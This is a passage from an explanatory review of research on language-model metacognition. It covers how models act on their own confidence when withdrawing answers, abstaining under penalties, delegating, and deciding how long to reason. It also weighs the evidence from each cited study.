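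Five models, including four versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. Eight others withdrew answers selectively, with average deltas from +21.0% for Gemma 3 12B to +39.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strangest was DeepSeek R1, which withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers even though every answer in four of the five groups was right.

Cacioli describes keeping every answer as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would also keep every answer. On six trick questions about made-up words, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept every answer and bet on every answer. They seem not to have noticed any problem, in which case they had no reason to withdraw an answer or decline a bet.

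In the sixth group, before attempting a question, the model chose whether to answer it directly, ask for a hint or decline. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly on 98.6% of these questions, despite having the highest delta in the other groups. Cacioli takes this as a sign that judging an answer afterwards and preparing for a hard question are separate abilities.

The scoring suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that Sonnet had little to gain from asking for hints. A right answer earned full credit if the model answered directly and half credit if it used a hint, while declining earned a quarter. A hint could therefore raise the expected score only when the model had less than a 50% chance of being right without one. Sonnet's score of 0.910 on the 72 questions is consistent with 65 right answers in 71 direct attempts, plus one right answer with a hint. At that success rate, answering almost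 everything directly was close to the best policy. Perfect use of hints on the six questions it got wrong would have added only three points out of 72.

Sonnet's high average delta also depends on very few errors. Its delta was +93.0% on the number comparisons, where it made only two mistakes on 88 questions (97.7% accuracy). If the five groups count equally, leaving out the number comparisons lowers its average delta from 39.4% to about 26%.

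The battery has other limits. Cacioli asked each model each question only once, and he acknowledges that a choice between "keep" and "withdraw" may partly measure a model's style of responding. He also chose the cut-offs between the types of model for convenience, and moving them by five percentage points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. He describes the rankings by accuracy and by delta as largely inverted, but he reports a correlation of +0.16 between the two, so "unrelated" would be more accurate. The battery is good evidence that models differ in how readily they withdraw answers, but weaker evidence about why they differ.

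### Raising the price of a wrong answer

Changing the stakes while keeping the questions the same gives a more direct test of control. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *c* that answers can expect to score

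c − (1 − c) × λ.

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, only when the model's confidence *c* is above λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to about 91% with a penalty of 10 and about 99% with a penalty of 100.

The models hardly responded to the penalty for wrong answers. Even when it reached 100, they almost never abstained, including on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on these questions averaged about 51%. If that figure is accurate, answering with a penalty of 10 loses an average of 4.4 points per question. Yet at penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain matched the best choice given its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

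Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing, but making the decision for them helped a lot. When Wang and colleagues applied the λ / (1 + λ) rule to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence, its average score at high penalties rose from −0.688 to −0.004 (after dividing by 1 + λ so that scores at different penalties are comparable). The model could therefore have avoided most of its losses by using the confidence it had already stated.

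This is the clearest evidence that models fail to act on their own confidence, but the same data show that their confidence was also inaccurate. At high penalties, all ten models still scored below zero under the ideal rule, so they would have done better by refusing every question. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, stated confidence was much closer to accuracy and the rule helped less. Averaged over all penalties, the rule improved Gemini 3 Flash's score by 0.107 on Humanity's Last Exam but by only 0.020 on GPQA.

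The prompt may have worsened the results. It told models to "Provide your best answer" and then state their confidence, which encouraged them to answer and asked for their confidence only after they had decided. The version that told models to use their confidence kept this wording. Several of the ten models were also small, cheap versions of larger ones.

A benchmark from the research company Prolific supports the same conclusion. In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne gave 12 frontier models and 460 people seven tasks that tested how well they judged their uncertainty, acted on it and learned from feedback. Most of the models gave usable confidence estimates but did not act on them suitably, and only one was well calibrated and also bet rationally. The most accurate models routinely approved their own mistakes.

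The people also had a gap between monitoring and control, but they tended to be too afraid of losses, while the models were overconfident. People were clearly better than the models only at noticing when a question needed clarification. Petrova and colleagues have announced a preprint but so far published only a summary without figures for individual models, so it's hard to tell how much of the models' bad betting came from overconfidence and how much from ignoring their own confidence when they bet.

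### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Other experiments have found that models do use their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment on factual questions with four options each.

In phase 1, the models had to answer every question, and the researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. In phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its phase 1 confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. By the λ / (1 + λ) rule,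 this threshold suits a test in which a wrong answer loses about 3.3 times as many points as a right answer gains.

In phase 3, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly, using activation steering. They took 25 questions where the model strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 where it favoured its answer less, then calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets. They added this difference to the model's activations on new questions to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest setting for low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting for high confidence.

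In phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence from phase 1 still predicted which questions they would skip. But they didn't follow the instruction exactly. At a threshold of 46%, for example, GPT-4o abstained half the time when it was 80% confident.

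These results make it hard to argue that models never use their confidence, but they don't show that models use it well. GPT-4o's decisions about whether to answer followed its confidence, but it lost many right answers by abstaining. If it would have given the same answers in phase 2 as in phase 1, it abstained on about 53% of the questions it would have got right and 63% of those it would have got wrong. This is a rough estimate, because some of its answers would have changed.

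The steering result also has a weakness, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining. The pattern could therefore push the model directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing its confidence in the answer. They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the abstain option, but this calculation also counts the probability of abstaining as a kind of confidence.

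Getting the models to abstain also took some work. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. In phase 4, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This is a sensible way to test whether a model *can* use its confidence, but it provides little evidence about whether a model does so under an ordinary prompt.

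### Two games

Psychologists can't ask animals how sure they are, so they sometimes let an animal opt out of a hard trial and see when it does. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method into two games that don't require a model to state its confidence.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to maximise the team's right answers. The model first sees how the teammate did on earlier questions. A good player would pass the questions it finds hard to the teammate and answer the rest. But a model might do this just by noticing that a question looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as the topic, the length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer.

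Many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, though the link was weak. The correlation between getting a question right in an earlier test and choosing to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model when the measure was instead the model's uncertainty, based on the spread of its probabilities over the possible answers. Newer models generally did better.

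Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for its team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone. It did so on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. Other models often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Some delegated too little even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. Ackerman suspects this habit came from their later training. If so, a model could have a useful signal and still lose points by answering too often.

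In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before. The prompt leaves out its old answer, says (truthfully or not) that the answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. To do this deliberately, the model has to anticipate what it would normally say and avoid it. Changing the prompt can by itself change the answer, so Ackerman compared the results with those from a prompt that said only that the earlier response had been lost.

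Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase. Some could have done this without anticipating anything, for example by choosing less plausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman tested alternative explanations like these and could rule them out on both sets of multiple-choice questions for only three models, all from OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. These models did well in this game despite their reluctance to delegate in the other, so the two games probably measure different skills.

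### Consistent decisions from optimistic estimates

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) attributes most of the problem to monitoring. The researchers offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the task and learned whether it had succeeded. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could do half of them on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all.

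Every model overestimated its chances of success. But with few exceptions, each accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them otherwise. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the models lost money because the estimates were too high.

"Rational" is a fairly weak standard here. The researchers told the models to maximise profit, so with equal stakes the models should have accepted any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. The researchers instead allowed each model its own threshold, which could change with its winnings, and worked out what attitude to risk would justify it. All the models were risk-averse. The results show that the models' decisions followed their stated confidence, as coupling requires, but not that the models chose a threshold suited to the goal.

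Some of the improvement over the nine contracts also looks more like better control than better monitoring. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. Yet it was no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, and its estimates had fallen only a little. It had mostly become more selective. GPT-4.1 barely changed after similar failures.

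The same researchers measured confidence during longer tasks, which is closer to what a student needs when deciding whether to abandon a method. They gave ten models software problems with up to 70 steps and asked them after each step how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would complete. GPT-4o was the only model that became much less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others. If a model's confidence rises while it is failing, tying its actions more closely to that confidence won't help it stop.

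### What stated confidence measures

Barkan and colleagues treat a model's stated confidence as its belief about whether it will succeed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this.

In one experiment, eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its own answer and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". In all 24 combinations of model and question set, models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by between 2.8 and 25.9 percentage points. So the models had some ability to hold back their errors, but it was often weak.

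Kumaran then used AUROC to compare how well stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would later keep it. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average for keeping the answer than for correctness. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the possible answers predicted both about equally well.

This difference could arise simply because a model decides by comparing its confidence with a threshold. Its confidence would then predict the decision very well even if it were just a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with the answer probabilities. In the four non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance). Part of the stated confidence therefore seems to reflect readiness to stand by an answer, separately from the evidence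 for it.

Evidence from inside one model supports this. A probe of Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered, before it saw any mention of abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right was 0.66. Kumaran also changed how often the model abstained by steering it with a pattern built from these activations. Because the model had not yet seen an abstain option, this test avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment.

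The argument is weaker for reasoning models. Their stated confidence also predicted their decisions better than it predicted correctness, but their answer probabilities often tracked correctness less well than their stated confidence did. Removing what these two measures share therefore doesn't cleanly separate evidence from commitment.

If Kumaran is right, agreement between a model's stated confidence and its decisions is weaker evidence than it seems that the model acts on its confidence. A student might decide to hand in an answer and then say she is 90% sure because she has already decided. Her confidence would always match her decisions without guiding them. Overconfidence in the contract experiment could similarly come from a general readiness to accept work, which raises both the estimate and the chance of saying yes. The fault would then lie partly in control, and we couldn't tell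 how much from the estimates alone.

### Following confidence and setting the threshold

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments test two different skills. One is holding back the answers that seem least likely to be right, and the other is deciding how sure one needs to be before answering, given the penalty for a mistake. A student might have only the first skill if she always skips the questions she is least sure of, but skips the same number whether a wrong answer loses her one mark or ten.

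Most of the evidence that models use their confidence shows them withholding less certain answers when the payoff is fixed. Wang and colleagues changed the payoff and found that models made almost no adjustment. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues got models to change their threshold for answering, but their prompt stated the threshold as a level of confidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, and they may fail at this step.

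*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also supports the explanation that models often have the parts of this skill but don't combine them unless a prompt makes them. In its experiment, frontier models refused more questions as the penalty for wrong answers grew, though not by the right amount. They chose better when they decided whether to answer in a separate step, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

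How a prompt presents abstaining can affect a model's behaviour more than the stakes do. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, one group found that telling a model to abstain changed its behaviour more than changing the size of the penalty did. Another found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. This helps explain why GPT-4o skipped more than half of the questions in Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' second phase, where the prompt warned that some questions might have no right answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Wang and colleagues asked for the model's best answer and got almost no abstentions. Following a prompt's tone is somewhat reasonable, because the tone is evidence of what the user wants. But a model with good strategic control would also take into account the hundred-point penalty for a mistake.

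The order of the steps could matter too. In the contract experiment, the model wrote its estimated chance of success immediately before its decision, so it could use the estimate when deciding. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model gave its answer before its confidence. Running both experiments with the order reversed would be a simple test of this.

Differences between model generations explain less. Ackerman found that newer models did better, but Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except among Claude models. In Cacioli's battery, the delta on calibration questions rose with size among GPT-5.4 models, fell among Qwen models and stayed about the same among Gemma models.

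More recent tests still find problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models as agents in situations where they should sometimes not act. When they should have abstained, proprietary models did so 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.9% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across models and types of task, better performance when acting was right tended to go with slightly worse performance when abstaining was right (a correlation of −0.25). One possible explanation is that some models are more inclined to act than others but no better at telling when they should.

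*Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) gave models legal questions, some with the correct answer removed. When it was missing, most models still picked a wrong answer. Some of the models tested were decision models, which return a probability for each option, including "none of these". These probabilities distinguished fairly well between questions with and without a correct answer (AUROC 0.73 to 0.89). A user could therefore set a threshold on the probabilities based on how serious a wrong citation would be, instead of accepting whatever the model chose.

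Training could in principle teach a model to set this threshold itself, but early attempts have had mixed results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt left the model's decisions insensitive to it. In another attempt, a single model trained to handle different penalties responded only weakly to them, but models trained separately for each penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. Models can therefore learn when to abstain under fixed stakes, but learning to adjust to changing stakes seems to be harder.

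## Deciding how long to think

A model decides once per question whether to answer or abstain, but it could stop reasoning at any line of its trace. Thinking longer often improves an answer but takes more time and money, so a model with strategic control would do it only where the improvement is worth it.

### The value of more thinking

The basic rule is to keep thinking as long as

expected gain in the chance of being right × worth of a right answer > cost of the extra thinking.

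Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and another 1,000 tokens cost 0.02. If those tokens would raise the chance of being right from 0.90 to 0.91, they are worth only 0.01, so the model should stop. If they would raise it from 0.40 to 0.55, they are worth 0.15, so the model should go on. If a right answer were worth 10, the model should go on in the first case too, because the tokens would then be worth 0.10.

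The rule depends on how much more thinking is expected to help, which is different from confidence. A student who has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and would still have a 5% chance after another hour, should move on even though she is very unsure. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared models' shorter and longer answers to the same questions and found a similar pattern. Length made little difference on questions that were easy for a model or that it could hardly ever solve. On questions it could solve some of the time, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in its correct attempts, or slightly shorter, and fell when the reasoning was shorter or longer than that. A model that always thought longest on the questions it was least sure about would therefore waste a lot of effort on ones it could hardly ever solve.

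A model also has to look far enough ahead. Setting up a method might take 1,000 tokens and improve nothing until another 1,000 finish the calculation. If all 2,000 raise the chance of being right from 0.40 to 0.70, the gain of 0.30 outweighs the 0.04 penalty for using them. But a model that considered only the first 1,000 would stop, because they bring no gain on their own.

*MetaCtrl* uses this rule to define overthinking as continuing after the expected gain no longer justifies more thinking, and underthinking as stopping while it still does. Nobody can observe the expected gain directly, so researchers usually infer these failures from reasoning length and accuracy, and those inferences can be disputed.

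### Early demonstrations

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that early reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary models to answer 2 plus 3. In one response, QwQ-32B-Preview, one of these early models, gave its first solution in 39 tokens, then gave 12 more, including checks in binary and Roman numerals, for a total of 901 tokens.

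The same thing happened on real mathematics problems. In more than 92% of responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was already right. The models wrote more on harder problems but repeated themselves more on easier ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the easier levels of one problem set and 3.0 at the harder levels.

The 92% figure depends on knowing that the first answer was right, and the model doesn't have that information while it is checking. On the easiest problem set, QwQ wrote about 455 tokens after its first solution. At the rate per token in the example above, they would carry a penalty of about 0.009, so checking would be worthwhile if it corrected one answer in a hundred. It wouldn't be worthwhile for 2 plus 3, where there is no error to correct. Chen and colleagues found better evidence of waste when they trained QwQ on its own responses to be more concise.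 It then used 48.6% fewer tokens on a set of competition problems without losing accuracy.

Several of the same researchers then studied hard problems in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They used "underthinking" in a slightly different sense, to mean leaving a promising line of thought too early, which can happen even in a very long trace. On 30 competition problems, wrong responses had more than three times as many tokens as right ones and switched between ideas about five times as often.

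Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so the researchers checked whether the abandoned ideas would have worked. They showed each idea to two other models, along with the correct answer, and asked whether the idea could lead to that answer. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one idea that passed this test. But about 18% of the bad ideas in a validation sample also passed. If those mistakes were independent, a response with ten bad ideas would have an 87% chance of at least one passing, so the 70% figure is very weak evidence that the models abandoned good ideas.

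Their intervention is more convincing. For the first 600 tokens of each new idea, they made words such as "alternatively" less likely. QwQ's accuracy on the 30 problems rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, gained only one point, and a prompt telling it to finish every idea slightly lowered its score. So some early models did give up on ideas too soon, but this probably explains only a small share of their errors.

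Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made mathematics problems unsolvable by removing a necessary fact. One problem, for example, asked how many metres James runs in a week without giving the length of his sprints. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on these problems, compared with 1,226 on the complete versions, even though more thinking couldn't supply the missing fact. It pointed out the gap and declined to answer only 16.5% of the time. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote an average of 202 tokens and declined 46.9% of the time.

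Reasoning training didn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more when a fact was missing, but it declined 55.7% of the time, more often than any of the ordinary models.

Fan and colleagues report that models often noticed the gap in a question early, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) measures this in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model identified the problem in its trace for nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but in 42.7% of those cases it still made up an answer. Ten training updates reduced that to 4.5%. Even before the training, a probe of the model's activations could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.957. The training therefore appears to have taught the model to act on a problem it could already detect.

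### Models with effort settings

Many developers now let users choose how much a model thinks. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max" and Claude's from "low" to "max", while Gemini offers several thinking levels. No single setting suits every question. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking answered 97.4% of the questions that test for overthinking, but only 32.1% of those that test for underthinking. So even after the user picks a setting, the model still has to decide which questions need more thought.

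The strongest current models seem to think longer on harder tasks, at least to some extent. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave ten models interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, and compared how long they thought on the hardest and easiest quarters of the tasks. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra thought 2.3 times as long on the hardest quarter as on the easiest, and Claude Fable 5.1 thought 2.0 times as long. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max thought at most 1.07 times as long.

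Models that thought more did not reliably solve more tasks. Astra, the best of the ten models, used only 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0% of the tasks.

This suggests that models can adjust their effort to some extent, but it doesn't show that they decide how much effort a task deserves. They may write more on a harder puzzle simply because there is more to work through, though certain reasoning models write less on the hardest versions of some other puzzles. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) separates these possibilities by giving models an exam of 5, 10 or 20 questions with one token budget for the whole exam.

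As the budget got tighter, the correlation between a question's difficulty and the effort models gave it fell from 0.33 with five questions to 0.11 with twenty. It should have held steady or risen if the models were planning which questions deserved more effort. A question's point value had almost no effect on how much the models wrote about it or when they attempted it. With twenty questions, position mattered far more than points (a correlation of −0.48), because the models wrote a lot on early questions and had less of the budget left for later ones.

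*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* reasonably concludes that the models reacted to difficulty after starting a question rather than planning for it. But the exam mostly tested open models, such as Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models that adjusted best on the CAPTCHAs might also be better at dividing their thinking among exam questions.

### Confidence and the length of reasoning

A model that used its confidence well would usually think differently when sure than when unsure. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on 100 problems involving text, code and images. Each model estimated its chance of success before doing any work, then stated its confidence again after answering. The researchers sorted the problems by each estimate into low (bottom 30%), middle and high (top 30%) groups.

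For most models, accuracy rose with both estimates, but reasoning length followed no consistent pattern. Anthropic's models often wrote less when confident, while several open-weight models wrote more. Low confidence did not reliably lead to extra reasoning in any of the nine models.

This is weaker evidence of bad control than it looks, because low confidence doesn't always justify more thinking. One of the models got only 4% of the problems right, so it may have been sensible for it to give up quickly on questions it had little chance of solving. To establish that the models were making a mistake, the study needed to show that more effort on the doubtful problems would have helped.

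They did this for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by building a harness that made the decisions for it:

1. The model estimates its chance of success without starting to solve the problem.
2. It solves the problem, states its confidence in the answer and gives a reason.
3. A small classifier uses the two numbers to decide whether to trust the answer or ask for another attempt.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, and the harness tells it to try a different method.
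5. If there are several attempts, the model judges them in a fresh context and picks one, without seeing the confidence scores.

On 1,859 questions from three benchmarks, accuracy rose from 48.3% with a single attempt to 56.9% with the harness. The gain was 12 points on expert-level science questions, 10 on coding and 5 on problems with images. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions where the model's confidence in its first answer was low. Accuracy on those questions rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy in the high-confidence group fell from 67% to 64%.

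So Sonnet could have found many more right answers on questions where its confidence was already low. The harness raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and the average cost per question by $0.49, from $0.29 to $0.78. By the rule for further thinking, the harness is worth using if a right answer is worth more than about $5.70.

### How much comes from extra attempts

The harness averaged 2.4 attempts per question, and extra attempts help even without a confidence signal. When Cao and colleagues had Sonnet make four independent attempts at every question and then had a model produce a final answer from them, accuracy rose to 53.7%. This gain was about three-fifths of the harness's. The harness did better with fewer attempts and at a little over half the cost ($0.78 compared with $1.42), which suggests that choosing where to retry helps. But the two systems also differed in what the model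 saw when it retried and in how they picked the final answer, so this comparison can't isolate the value of the confidence signal.

A cleaner comparison keeps the number of attempts the same and chooses at random which questions to retry. Cao and colleagues ran it on only 100 questions:

| Method | Average attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.00 | 44.0% |
| Random retries | 2.58 | 45.7% |
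| Full harness | 2.58 | 47.0% |

On these figures, a little over half of the gain came from extra attempts alone. But the difference between random retries and the harness is only about one question in a hundred, and the 95% interval for the harness runs from 37% to 57%. Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the gain does not come simply from more attempts is plausible, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

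On the same 100 questions, Sonnet's confidence was useful for deciding where to stop. When the harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random. It's unclear how many additional right answers this produced.

The paper's title also slightly overstates the result. The classifier had learned from 100 graded answers how Sonnet's confidence related to its accuracy, while Sonnet had no such record. A simple hand-made rule using the same two numbers scored 42.0%, lower than a single attempt (though again within the margin of error). Sonnet was also the only one of the nine models whose estimates passed all the researchers' checks for discrimination and calibration. Several of the others ranked their answers well but were far too confident, and Gemma 4's estimate before solving was barely better than chance. It is unclear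 how much a harness like this would help them.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) raises the same issue with newer systems. It adds an explicit step in which an agent decides what work is worth doing next. This step improved results in every comparison at the main budget settings, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. Without it, agents often stopped improving as the budget grew. But the agent with the extra step also used more of its budget, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work, which makes it harder to tell how well it chose that work. The result is still interesting, because stopping with a useful part of the budget unused is a form of underthinking.

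### Better answers with fewer tokens

If a model improves while writing less, extra computation cannot explain the improvement. This makes *MetaCtrl*, the controller that steers a model at breaks in its reasoning trace, a useful complement to the harness.

The controller has 4 billion parameters and was trained with rewards based on the outcome. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Among right answers to the same problem, shorter ones earned a bonus of up to 0.5. A right answer of any length therefore scored higher than a wrong one, and stopping early with a wrong answer earned no bonus.

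Attaching the controller to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model raised the model's average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut the number of tokens by 47.3%. The controller also worked on models it had not been trained with. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with 53.7% fewer tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed about the same (62.3% before, 62.1% after) with 45.6% fewer.

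Training mostly made the controller less likely to hurry the model. On the hardest level of one mathematics set, the untrained controller prompted the model to be more concise 86.9% of the time and let it continue 0.6% of the time. After training, the controller let the model continue 77.2% of the time. The trained controller also stopped the model less often on harder problems, at 5% of the breaks on the hardest problems compared with 15% on the easiest.

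Much larger models did this job worse. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the controller, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same mathematics set fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, because Luna often cut its reasoning short on difficult problems. This suggests that a model that is good at solving problems isn't necessarily good at deciding when to stop. However, Luna was controlling another model's reasoning, so the result doesn't test self-control. Luna also had no training for this role and may have misjudged how much time a much weaker model needed.

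The right amount of thinking also depends on how much weight the developers give to saving tokens. When they doubled the bonus for short answers, the controller cut more tokens, but accuracy on the same set fell to 82.0%, lower than with no controller.

These experiments show that the models could reach right answers with far less text, but not whether the models had any sense of when to stop. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models do have this sense, and that the usual method of sampling one token at a time hides it. They propose a different sampling method to reveal it. If they are right, part of the problem is how developers run the models.

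### When a long trace is sensible

A good objection to much of this research is that using more tokens takes few resources and can prevent serious errors. If a right answer were worth 1,000 instead of 1 in the earlier example, another 1,000 tokens would only need to raise the chance of being right by one in 50,000 to break even. An engineer who checks a bridge calculation three times isn't overthinking, even if the first answer was right.

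Several recent results show that long reasoning traces can improve performance. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of AI models work together on a simulated bomb. Teams using Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded 20.4% of the time without thinking, 30.6% with up to 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no limit. Teams with the 4,096-token limit timed out less often than those without thinking, but they took more wrong actions. Someone who tested only that limit might have concluded that thinking helps little.

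The same was true of the CAPTCHAs in *TuringSpace*, where a higher effort setting raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 29.6% to 74.4%. If tokens are cheap, Sonnet was underthinking at the lower setting.

More thinking doesn't help every model. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested effort settings on simulated research tasks, following a preregistered plan. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored poorly.

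The objection also weakens a common argument that long reasoning causes mistakes. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, with a lot of overlap between the two groups. But difficult questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers, so a model could think for the right amount of time and still show this pattern.

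However, the objection doesn't justify every case of long reasoning. Higher stakes don't justify more thinking when the expected gain is zero, as with 2 plus 3 or a problem with a missing number. Low token prices don't justify long reasoning in a model that gets more answers right when a controller makes it write less. And when several questions share a fixed budget, thinking longer about one leaves less time for the others, whatever the price of a token.

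Researchers often judge models by a trade-off between accuracy and length that the models were never given. Chen and colleagues didn't tell QwQ the penalty for each token or the reward for a right answer, and training with rewards that ignore length does little to encourage brevity. A fairer test would state the penalty and the reward in the prompt, vary them and measure whether the length of the reasoning changes accordingly. The exam in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* comes close, since the models were told that some questions were worth more points than others, and they put hardly any extra effort into those questions.

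## Choosing an approach and changing it

A student can spend the right amount of time on a problem and still fail because she used the wrong method. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., 2025) divides control over the approach into three parts. Strategy selection means choosing an approach that suits the task. Goal management means setting and ordering goals, and adjusting them along the way. Evaluation means judging how well the reasoning as a whole is going, and changing course if necessary.

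### Evaluation and verification

Evaluation differs from verification, which checks whether a particular step or conclusion is correct. Suppose the student integrates by parts five times without an algebra mistake. She would find no errors by verifying each line, but if she evaluated her approach, she would notice that the integral is now longer than the one she started with. Conversely, a student who finds a sign error in a sound approach should fix the error and carry on.

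Verifying a step requires a standard for that step, such as a rule of algebra. Evaluating an approach requires a comparison with the alternatives. If only a right answer earns marks, the student should change method when

P(solve in the time left | switch) > P(solve in the time left | stay).

Someone with ten minutes left to solve a problem should drop a method with a 20% chance of working for one with a 50% chance, even if they have already spent half an hour on the first. That half hour matters only if it has brought them closer to an answer.

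We can't judge control by counting changes of approach, because Schoenfeld's students changed too rarely and some early reasoning models seem to have changed too often.

### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li and colleagues drew 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human reasoning and looked for them in the traces of people and models.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Invariants: properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout | logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
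| Metacognitive controls: selecting, monitoring and adapting the reasoning | self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Representations: ways of organising knowledge and steps | sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organisation |
| Operations: actions that build or change those representations | context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

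Compositionality means building complex ideas from simpler ones, and productivity means forming endless new thoughts from a limited set of parts. Selective attention is picking out the details that matter. Forward chaining is reasoning from known facts towards the goal, and backward chaining is reasoning from the goal to what it would require.

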